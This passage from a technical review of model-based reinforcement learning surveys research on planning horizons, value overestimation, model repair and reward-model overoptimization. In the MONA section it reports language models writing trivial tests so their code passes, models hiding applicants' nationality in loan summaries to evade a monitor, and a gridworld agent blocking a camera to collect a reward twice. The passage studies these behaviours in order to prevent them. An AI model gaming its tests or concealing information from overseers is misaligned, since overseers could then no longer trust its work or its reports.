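With ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe effective horizon is then 11 if δ = 0.01 and 101 if δ = 0.0001, so a model that is a hundred times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long. The tolerance also becomes stricter relative to the return, since an inversion of 1 is 9% of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at 101.

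Every longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same error. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a room until it falls through a trapdoor, after which it earns nothing. Button A is harmless and button B opens the trapdoor 1% of the time, but the learned model swaps the two. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A returns 11 and always pressing B returns 10, while the model predicts the reverse, so the inversion is 1. At a horizon of 101, the returns are 101 and 50.5, so the same 1% error produces an inversion of 50.5.

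This is a worst case. Most models with an error of 1% don't confuse the two actions that matter most, and can plan much further ahead without a large inversion. The theorem also depends on the single worst prediction. The maze model that lets the agent walk through a wall is completely wrong about that step, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2, even if all its other predictions are perfect. A developer can't measure the largest error without knowing the true dynamics everywhere, so the formula is better for understanding the tradeoff between error and horizon than for setting a horizon.

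The same reasoning gives a milder limit for reward errors. If the dynamics are correct, reward errors of at most ρ per step add up to at most ρ times the effective horizon. Inversions larger than ε are therefore impossible up to a horizon of ε/ρ, which is 100 for ε = 1 and ρ = 0.01. Halving the horizon halves the largest possible damage from reward errors, but it cuts the damage from small dynamics errors to about a quarter.

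### What happens where the rollout stops

A five-step rollout contains no information about the sixth step. If the agent is supposed to care about the long run, something else must estimate the rest of the return. In MBPO and many later methods this is a learned value function Q(s, a), which trains by moving each estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

the reward for the step plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The value function is therefore another learned proxy, and the policy optimizes against it.

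Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a serious weakness in this arrangement. It involves edge-of-reach states, which a rollout can reach on its last step but never earlier, whatever the policy does. Suppose that all recorded states are at position 0 on a line, the agent moves at most one unit per step, and rollouts last three steps. Position 3 is then an edge-of-reach state, and the failure develops as follows:

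1. A rollout arrives at position 3 on its last step and ends.
2. Training uses the estimated value of position 3 to update the value of position 2. It never updates position 3 itself, because no rollout takes an action from there.
3. The network happens to value position 3 at 50, although the best true return from any position is 10. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards on the way, the estimate for position 2 rises to 45, for position 1 to 40.5 and for position 0 to about 36.
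4. The policy now heads for position 3. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the estimates for nearby positions tends to raise the estimate for position 3 as well, and the next round of updates starts from a higher number.

Position 2 doesn't cause this problem. Some rollouts end there too, but others pass through it on their second step, so training can correct its value.

The failure can occur even when the dynamics contain no error. To show this, Sims and colleagues took MOBILE, a leading offline method with an uncertainty penalty, and replaced its learned dynamics with the true dynamics. The true dynamics involve no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears and every method of this kind becomes the same algorithm. The table gives scores on six of the nine datasets, along with scores for their own method, RAVL.

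| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

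With a perfect simulator, results were far worse on Walker and on some of the Hopper data, though they mostly held up on Half-cheetah. Exploitation of the dynamics can't explain these failures, because the dynamics were correct. It also can't explain why value estimates exploded when the method ran with learned dynamics and no penalty. Those estimates would have required rewards of around 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional world, supplying correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, completely fixed the problem.

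RAVL trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate. The estimates vary most at edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest one reduces the values of these states most. Short rollouts therefore still needed pessimism, but about values instead of dynamics. Sims and colleagues found that the usual penalties on uncertain dynamics tend to be large where their value ensemble disagrees. They conclude that methods such as MOPO worked on these benchmarks mainly because their penalties happened to suppress edge-of-reach values. They acknowledge that learned dynamics are already very accurate on these benchmarks, so exploitation of the dynamics may matter more on harder tasks. Overestimation at edge-of-reach states should be less severe in MBPO's original setting, where the agent can visit those states in the real environment and learn their actual values.

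### Long rollouts that stop where the model is uncertain

Ni and colleagues, whose Bayesian agent was willing to try the unfamiliar slot machine, took the opposite approach and made rollouts much longer. After a rollout of H steps, the estimate of the return is

(discounted rewards over the H steps) + γ^H × Q(last state, next action).

The factor γ^H shrinks any error in the value function. If Q overrates the last state by 100 and γ = 0.99, the error adds 95 to the estimate after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512 steps. However, a longer horizon also makes the estimate rely more on the dynamics model.

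The NEUBAY algorithm has no fixed rollout length. It stops each rollout when the disagreement within an ensemble of 100 models exceeds the highest level found on the recorded data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already adapted MBPO's rollouts to where the model is reliable. MOReL also stops rollouts at uncertain points, but it penalizes the agent heavily there, whereas NEUBAY uses the value function to estimate the remaining return. NEUBAY also normalizes the signals inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In one test without this normalization, predictions began to diverge after about 10 steps.

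In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened the rollouts by lowering the threshold to a level that 10% of the recorded steps exceed, the average score on twelve robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value function severely overestimated returns.

NEUBAY set the best score so far on 7 of its 33 datasets, but it averaged lower than the best conservative competitor on all four benchmarks, narrowly on the twelve robot datasets (80.1 against 83.6) and widely on maze navigation (28.8 against 64.9). Long rollouts can therefore replace an explicit penalty when the model is good and its uncertainty estimates show where it fails. If the ensemble's models share a mistake, the uncertainty estimates can miss it and the rollout continues.

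MBPO's results don't contradict this, because its 200-step rollouts ran to a fixed length instead of stopping when the model became unreliable. A good rollout length depends on the starting state and on how accurately the value function estimates returns after the rollout ends.

### Rewards without a rollout

When a reward model scores a chatbot's single answer, there is no rollout to shorten, because the score covers the whole answer. Search guided by a verifier does have a depth, and the verifier's errors can build up as the search gets deeper. Agents that act over many steps raise a different concern, because an early action can make a later reward easier to exploit.

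Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with a very short training horizon. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for all the rewards that follow it, but MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

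In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, however simple, and another for code that passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, while the code earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1 against trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it reinforces trivial tests, which lead to a total of 2 rather than 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so trivial tests have no advantage.

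Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards, so only the training horizon differed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its code earned high rewards but did badly on held-out tests. Under MONA it earned lower rewards and wrote better code. (They had first prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.)

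In another experiment, a language model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

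The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The last experiment used a gridworld in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noise added to the overseer's approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

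MONA does not prevent hacks that earn their reward in a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test case and prints the expected answer. MONA would reinforce that code because the reward arrives in the same step. The overseer's approval is also a proxy, and an action that merely persuades the overseer gets approval immediately. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack for later, but it does not fix any of the reward-model problems that arise when a policy optimizes one answer at a time.

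The protection also depends on approval not being based on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it, the summaries again covertly conveyed the applicant's nationality. Their tone influenced the frozen model, and the approval rewarded that influence.

An overseer who can't see outcomes must have good foresight, which can be hard to get or unavailable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA would probably not have found move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, because even expert players first took it for a mistake. They intend MONA for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for present systems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the ideal approval in the gridworld with a learned overseer. The best version produced no observed hacking,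 but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These were small pilot runs, so more training might narrow the gap. For now, they are evidence that a safe learned overseer can still give too little information to teach the task.

### Three things called a short horizon

Short rollouts, heavier discounting and myopic training restrict different things. Short rollouts limit how long the agent relies on the dynamics model, but the agent still pursues the long-run return through its value function. Heavier discounting makes later rewards count for less. Myopic training removes rewards beyond a fixed point from the training signal. The table shows how each affects a reward of 100 that is 50 steps ahead.

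| Restriction | Example setting | Present value of the reward | What the agent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts | 5 simulated steps, γ = 0.99 | 60.5, if the value function is accurate | Errors in the value function |
| Heavier discounting | γ = 0.9 | 0.5 | Errors in near-term rewards, or very large errors in later ones |
| Myopic training | One step, as in MONA | 0, apart from the overseer's approval | Errors in the immediate reward and the approval |

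Heavier discounting is a weak defence against reward hacking because a large enough reward can outweigh it. With γ = 0.9, a hack that yields a reward of 1,000 after 20 steps is still worth 122 at the start. One-step training, by contrast, gives the action that sets up the hack no credit for that later reward.

The safe-horizon theorem is about discounting, so a developer can't apply it by shortening rollouts. If δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe effective horizon is 11. A planner that simulates 11 steps but keeps γ = 0.99 and adds a learned value function still has an effective horizon of 100, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

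## Can the learned model be checked or corrected while it is being optimized?

Pessimism, closeness to known behaviour and short horizons all restrict the optimizer and leave the faulty model as it is. A developer can also repair the model. For a dynamics model, the usual loop is:

1. Optimize a policy or plan in the current model and run it in the real environment.
2. Record what happens, including where the model's predictions fail.
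3. Retrain the model on the old and new data, and start again.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the new data should come from the policy that was just optimized using the model. Suppose a developer collects data only once, and the model is wrong about a situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps. The average error on the data is tiny, but if the model makes that situation look better than it is, the optimizer favours policies that reach it, and the new policy may spend a fifth of its time there. The situation is then 2,000 times as common in the policy's behaviour as in the data. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the resulting loss grows with this ratio, and they construct cases where the loss is as large as the bound allows. A developer who can't predict the policy would need data that cover all states and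 actions about equally, which is impractical in a large world.

Their remedy takes half of each round's new data from the current policy and half from a broader source, such as an expert's demonstrations. Anything the policy does is then at least half as common in that round's data as in its own behaviour. In the example, one in ten new steps would show the error. The broader half matters because the policy's own data mostly expose errors that make its behaviour look good. If the model wrongly predicts that a good route is blocked, the policy never takes that route, so its own data never correct the mistake.

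*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) recommends the same loop for robots whose initial data can't be broad enough. A robot may also need new data because its hardware changes, even if nothing has exploited its model. In one of the team's projects, wear on a gripper's fingers lowered performance by 5% within 800 grasps.

### The box that teleported into a robot's hand

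Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, used this loop on a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. Their 1.4-billion-parameter world model predicted the robot's camera images. It learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play by the real robot, and the policy trained entirely inside the model.

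The policy found two tricks. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it as if pulled by an invisible force.

Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where neither trick could work, and recorded what happened. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of data in all. After each round they started again from the model trained on play data and fine-tuned it on that data plus every recording so far. The fine-tuned model no longer produced the impossible movements, and the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated demonstrations.

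Amigo and colleagues don't compare these recordings with another 4.4 hours of play, so it is unclear how much the exploiting policies' data contributed to the final success. But both errors remained after 16.5 hours of play, as we would expect from Ross and Bagnell's argument. A patch also covers only exploits that some policy has already found. A policy trained with PPO in the same world model lifted the real box in only one of 10 trials. It may have learned the task badly, but a different optimizer could also find errors that the seven rounds missed.

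These trials were safe to run because when either trick fails, the hand just closes on air. The policy could also change each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees per second at ten steps per second. Ibarz and colleagues list failures that do damage a robot and its surroundings, such as falls, collisions and jerky movements. If a model wrongly predicts that a car can brake in time on ice, a policy that exploits the error will crash the car if it is run to the end.

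A developer can limit the danger by restricting what the robot may do. Ibarz and colleagues describe grasping robots that reject any arm movement outside the space above a bin and stop when a sensor detects an impact. Such limits protect only against hazards the designer anticipated, and they may stop an exploit before it reveals the model's error. Ending a trial as soon as the outcome departs from the model's prediction would often be enough to prevent damage. A car on ice, for example, slows less than predicted well before it hits anything. This doesn't help with errors that give no early sign, such as misjudging how hard a robot can grip a glass before it shatters.

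### Labelling what the policy now writes

The corresponding loop for reward models is iterated preference learning. People compare answers from the latest policy, the reward model retrains on their choices, and the policy optimizes the new reward model. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Xiong, Dong and colleagues argue for collecting new comparisons on much the same grounds as Ross and Bagnell. Existing methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons would need that set to cover the whole, exponentially large space of prompts and answers.

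Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much the loop helps. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion in place of human judges. In each of four iterations, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these choices and a policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

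In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. That model had trained on four times as many comparisons as the first one, and more data by itself reduces overoptimization. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

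Most of the loop's gains came in the first three iterations, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Restarting each new policy from the original model was the most robust approach. When training instead continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second iteration and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights did better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

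Correcting a reward model doesn't undo what a policy has already learned from the model's errors. A planner avoids this problem because it can search again from scratch in the corrected model.

The gold model is also a more convenient judge than people, since it is right by definition. New rounds of human comparisons would not correct a mistake that most people share. Ibarz and colleagues also warn that a robot can exploit a learned reward even when the reward model keeps learning during training.

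Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons that target the exploit more directly. They start from a reward function that a person wrote and learn only a correction to it, from labeled comparisons between runs of the exploiting policy and runs of a reference policy. In one task, the written reward is average speed on a highway, and automated cars raise it by blocking the on-ramp so that nobody else can merge.

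Suppose a run that blocks the ramp earns a reward of 10, a reference run earns 6, and a person prefers the reference run. Raising the reference run's reward to 11 or lowering the blocking run's to 5 would fix the ranking, but raising the reference run's reward could teach the agent to copy a mediocre reference policy. The training loss therefore discourages changes to the rewards of preferred runs and of any pair that the written reward already ranks correctly, so the correction mostly lowers the exploit's reward.

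Across four tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the labels from the true reward. When they optimized the repaired rewards for longer, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the blood glucose control task.

### Asking which rollout is more realistic

Comparisons can also correct a dynamics model without a dangerous trial. In RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the labels say which of two imagined rollouts is physically more realistic. The learned dynamics model assigns each rollout σ a log-likelihood:

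ℓ(σ) = sum over steps of log p(next state | state, action)

The loss for a comparison is

−log [1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(rejected) − ℓ(chosen)))].

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the log-likelihood in place of the reward. Minimizing it raises the probability of the chosen rollout relative to the rejected one under the dynamics model.

Suppose an agent steps towards a wall, and the model assigns a 90% chance to the agent passing through and a 10% chance to it staying where it is. If a person chooses staying as the more realistic outcome, the loss is 2.3, and training shifts probability towards staying. But a person who judges task success may prefer the shortcut, as with the two maze routes. The loss is then 0.1, and training pushes the 90% higher.

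RENEW mostly queries states where an ensemble of models disagrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on maze models, each trained on 500 recorded steps. The table shows the share of moves the models predicted correctly before and after fine-tuning on 1,600 comparisons.

| Maze size | Before | Comparisons spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
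| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

A 10×10 maze has at most 400 combinations of cell and move, so an accuracy of 97.2% can still leave about 11 wrong predictions, and one may be enough for a planner to exploit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and model uncertainty but did not measure whether agents planned better with the repaired models. Like any ensemble method, targeting disagreement also overlooks mistakes that all the models share.

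A synthetic oracle, rather than people, labelled each pair by measuring which prediction was closer to the true next state, so the results show what comparisons can do when the labels contain no mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues intend the method for obvious violations that people recognize easily, such as walking through walls. People would find slightly wrong friction much harder to see.

Comparisons are also an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch. It took about a million of them to reach the accuracy that 1,000 recorded steps gave. The method therefore makes most sense for repairing a fairly good model in situations too dangerous or rare to record.

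Retraining a model on corrections alone can also degrade what it has already learned. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, evenly spread comparisons raised the model's average error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Amigo and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the original play data in every round of fine-tuning.

### Reading the actions back from a plan

The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues uses a small network to infer actions from the predicted states, and penalizes a plan when those actions differ from the planned ones. It requires no trials or human input, and it did better than clipping and early stopping in the earlier comparison.

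The world models in these tests predict one state for every block of five actions. Many different blocks lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the total of the five actions. On TwoRoom it predicted this total almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

Let g(z, z′) be the network's estimate of the total action that leads from state z to state z′. The mismatch of a plan is

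r = average over blocks of ‖g(predicted state before, predicted state after) − planned total‖²,

and the planner minimizes

predicted cost + λr.

The weight λ adjusts in each iteration to the spread of the two terms among the candidates.

Suppose a block's actions add up to 10 units to the right, but the model predicts a movement that normally takes 5. The mismatch is (10 − 5)² = 25. A plan that uses 5 units for the same predicted movement has no mismatch. The planner switches to this second plan if the penalty on the first, 25λ, is larger than the first plan's falsely predicted advantage.

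On Wall, the check raised the success rate from 39% to 76% and reduced the share of solved problems that the final plan lost from 52% to 10%. This achieved most of the improvement that came from correcting the position labels, without anyone having to identify the fault. The check also worked with other models and planners. With JEPA-WM and the MPPI planner, success on Wall rose from 56% to 94%. The network trained in minutes and added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time.

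Replanning leaves fewer errors for the check to correct. With replanning, the check raised success from 70% to 81% on Cube but only from 88% to 89% on Wall. It also helped little on Reacher, raising success from 37% to 41%. The actions there are torques on a robot arm's joints, and their total is less informative about the resulting movement.

The network is also a learned model, so a longer search may exploit it too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of planning iterations from 30 to 60, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%, still far above the 28% without the check.

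The check can also miss errors that don't affect the link between actions and movement. It would probably have missed the teleporting box, because the humanoid's hand moved much as the policy commanded and only the box behaved impossibly.

### What could check a reward model?

The actions and predicted states in a world model's plan constrain each other, so they can be checked against each other. A reward model's score can't be checked this way because it is a single number that many different answers could receive. Using several reward models doesn't solve this, since, as Afrin and Shihab proved, scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. Checking a reward model therefore requires information other than scores.

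Rule-based checkers can partly check a learned reward model while it is being optimized, by running a program on test cases, comparing a final answer with a known solution or counting words. They are dependable for what they measure, but many tasks have no such rule, and a policy can pass the check without doing the task, for example by writing code that just prints the expected answers.

A developer can also use a held-out judge, whose grades never enter the reward, to decide when to stop training. If 20 versions of a policy were equally good and the judge's errors were independent, the version with the highest grade would be overrated by about 1.9 standard deviations of the judge's noise on average. Training against the same judge for thousands of steps would inflate its grades much more. But if the judge learned from the same preferences as the reward model, it may give high grades to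 the same bad answers.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests stopping training when an automatic detector flags reward hacking. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, this gave better results than training with an ordinary reward model, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers, so this evidence depends on another AI judge.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads a sample of the policy's answers at regular intervals, focusing on those that training is reinforcing. If it finds a pattern of reward hacking, it adds a penalty for that pattern to the reward, at most one at a time. The system later drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers.

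As with the humanoid, the correction is based on the exploiting behaviour itself. But the robot's sensors recorded what happened to the box, whereas the language model only produces a judgement of an answer, which may miss a subtle exploit. Once its penalties are part of the reward, the policy also optimizes against them. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one known pattern by rule, the policy learned another that the judge still accepted.

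## What follows for agents whose dynamics and rewards are both learned?

In many of the experiments so far, the fault is in a single learned component. The drawer-opening planner, for example, used an exact simulator and a learned reward. A robot policy that trains inside a video model usually needs two learned components, because the video model produces only images and a second network has to classify whether they show success. The policy can then exploit an error in either network, or an error that arises only when the two are combined.

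### Two errors in one prediction

Let R̂ be the learned reward and F̂ the visit counts a policy would have if the learned dynamics were correct. The agent predicts a return of ⟨R̂, F̂⟩, while the true return is ⟨R, F⟩. Subtracting and adding ⟨R, F̂⟩, the true reward of the imagined visits, splits the difference into two terms:

predicted return − true return = ⟨R̂ − R, F̂⟩ + ⟨R, F̂ − F⟩

The first term is the reward error, weighted by where the imagined robot goes. The reward model therefore has to score imagined states, including some missing from its training data and some that couldn't exist. The second term is the dynamics error, which arises because the imagined robot goes where the real one wouldn't, and the true reward there is different.

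The robot in front of the shut door gets a return of 10 if it stays in the hall and 1 if it drives at the door and gets stuck. Suppose the dynamics model predicts that driving at the door leaves the robot halfway through the solid door. The designer would give that state a reward of 0, the same as being stuck. The reward model scores every real state correctly, but it has never trained on this one and gives it 2 per step, the same as the kitchen.

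| | Return from staying | Return from driving at the door |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics, true reward | 10 | 1 |
| Learned dynamics, true reward | 10 | 1 |
| True dynamics, learned reward | 10 | 1 |
| Learned dynamics, learned reward | 10 | 19 |

A developer who tested each learned model with a correct version of the other would find no error in any return, but the two learned models together send the robot into the door. In the formula, the second term is zero and the first is 2 × 9 = 18. Testing the reward model on real states would not reveal this error, because it weights the reward error by the real visits F instead of the imagined visits F̂.

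The two errors can also add up. If a plan is worth 1 less than the best one and each model's error raises the plan's estimated value by 0.6, either error alone leaves the ranking correct, but together they reverse it.

The optimizer ranks plans by a total that includes both models' errors, so it mostly exploits whichever error varies more. Suppose it picks the best of 100 equally good plans, and the errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the dynamics and 3 for the reward. The chosen plan is overrated by 7.9 on average. Perfecting the dynamics model lowers this only to 7.5, while perfecting the reward model lowers it to 2.5.

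### Policies trained inside video models

*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how robotics researchers first used learned world models to check or rank candidate actions, and later used them as simulators for training policies. These policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first learn by imitating demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can then improve them further, but it takes more trials than a real robot can easily provide.

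Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, trained such policies entirely inside a video model with about 5 billion parameters. A small classifier looks at the predicted frames and gives a reward of 1 if they show success. Three measures limit exploitation:

- Rollout control. The video model always receives the first real frame of the episode along with its latest predictions, which keeps the scene from drifting. Without that frame, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled over rollouts of 512 frames.
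- Starting states. Some rollouts begin from recorded frames shortly before the point where the starting policy tends to fail, so the model doesn't have to predict everything that leads up to it.
- Joint updating. After a first round of training, the improved policy runs in the real environment, and the video model trains further on those runs.

Policies that started from one demonstration per task improved their average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that served as the real environment. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO, with the same budget of 2,500 runs per group of tasks, reached 44.6%. An earlier method that also trains in a video model, but without these three measures, reached 50.9%.

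An ablation on two of the four task groups provides a comparison that was missing for the box-lifting humanoid. With 1,500 runs of the starting policy as training data for the video model, success averaged 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more runs of the same policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 runs of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from collecting the new data with the improved policy, as Ross and Bagnell's argument predicts, rather than from having more data. Before the video model was updated, success inside it could keep rising while real success lagged behind, but the two were closer afterwards.

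Starting rollouts near the point of failure had a smaller effect, and success fell from 82.5% to 79.7% without it. This is the branched rollout of Janner and colleagues in a new setting, except that no value function estimates what follows the rollout. That avoids the edge-of-reach problem, but it means that only the success classifier evaluates how the rollout ended.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tasks with several stages, such as packaging a phone in four steps. If each stage succeeds half the time, only one full rollout in eight reaches the fourth stage, and by then the video model has predicted three stages' worth of frames. WoVR+ instead starts a quarter of its rollouts at each stage, from recorded states, and rewards the policy for finishing that stage. Success on the whole task rose from 30% to 75%.

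Rewarding stages separately is a form of myopic training and has the same gap. A policy that finishes the first stage with an awkward grip earns the full reward for it, even if the grip makes the second stage fail. The method also needs a success detector for every stage, and each detector is another learned model the policy could exploit.

WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. The policy plans a short block of movements at a time, and adding independent noise to each movement makes the arm jitter in ways the video model predicts badly. WoVR+ instead adds the same random shift to every movement in the block. The changes are just as large, but the movements stay smooth, which keeps them closer to those in the training data.

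Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, left the video model fixed and used a form of pessimism. They compared predicted clips with recordings of what really happened and trained a network to estimate how unreliable a clip is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that score is H, the reward r becomes

(1 − αH) × r,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version of WoVR without joint updating reached 60.9%. Part of that 2.8-point lead may come from tuning, because Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group, and the best values ranged from 0.3 to 1. On a real humanoid robot, success rose from 27 of 40 trials to 32, a difference that chance could easily produce.

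The formula is weaker when a policy trains with GRPO, as it did here, because GRPO scales rewards by the group's standard deviation. If a false success is the only success in its group, cutting its reward from 1 to 0.5 also halves the standard deviation, so its normalized score doesn't change. The penalty helps only when the group also contains a more reliable success. For example, suppose two rollouts in a group of eight succeed and six fail, and H is 0.1 for the reliable success and 0.8 for the false one. An α of 1 then changes the two successes' normalized scores from 1.62 each to 2.41 and 0.20. Subtracting a penalty, as MOPO does, could rank a false success below a rollout scored as a failure.

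| System | Tested on | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | LIBERO, four groups of tasks | 40.5% | 69.5% |
| WoVR | Franka arm, three real tasks | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| WoVR | Piper arm, three real tasks | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| WoVR+ | Phone packaging, real robot | 30% | 75% |
| HaWMPO | LIBERO, three groups of tasks | 48.7% | 63.7% |
| HaWMPO | Humanoid, two real tasks | 67.5% | 80.0% |

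The table shows that policies can perform better on real robots after training against a learned world model and a learned reward model at once. It doesn't rank the methods, because their tasks and starting policies differ.

### Gains from a simulator that policies exploit

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent errors by training its video model on broader data. Human demonstrations mostly show success, so models trained on them tend to predict success even when the robot misses its grasp. One model proposed small tasks and another carried them out on a real robot, for up to eight hours without supervision. The resulting 30 hours of play contained many slips, collisions and missed grasps.

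They then fine-tuned policies inside the video model, using a learned estimate of progress as the reward. The starting policies had learned from at most ten demonstrations. Fine-tuning froze each policy's main network and trained only a small network that steers it, which probably kept the movements close to those the policy had already learned. Real success rates improved by as much as 65%. The gains were smaller in a video model trained on demonstrations, and real success eventually fell as the policy exploited failures that the model didn't predict.

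Several policies that exploited the demonstration-trained model still did well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that such a policy learns useful behaviour along with the exploit, and that the situations in which the exploit works never arise in reality. For example, if a carrot splits in two in the simulator, the policy may learn a pointless movement for handling two carrots, but the real robot never faces two. The humanoid's trick of waiting for the box to fly into its hand was different, because a policy can also wait in front of a real box. If they are right, an exploit does harm only if it changes what the policy does in situations that really occur, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

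Longer training worked less well because the video model's boundary between success and failure never quite matches the real one, and policies gradually learned to exploit the mismatch. Yin and colleagues recommend either stopping training early, based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to its starting point.

### When the reward model misreads the picture

In PlayWorld, rewards from vision-language models, which take images and text as input, were less reliable than the simple progress estimate and often destabilized training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) studied such rewards in an ordinary robot simulator. The policy acted in the environment itself, so the dynamics term was zero and only the reward could be wrong. On a robot-arm nut-assembly task, the vision-language model's reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero.

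The reward model often labeled clips as successes too early. On a can-moving task, it gave that label to 26.1% of clips that ended before the task was complete. Suppose it mislabels a beginner policy's failures at the same rate, and the policy succeeds in 1% of episodes. Then only about 4% of the rewards are for real successes, so training mostly reinforces whatever the rewarded failures have in common.

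Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the task instruction until the reward model made fewer mistakes on a few demonstrations. On the can task, false successes fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of true successes that the reward model recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. False successes usually do more harm because they reward the wrong behavior, while missed successes only slow learning. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the new instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success test.

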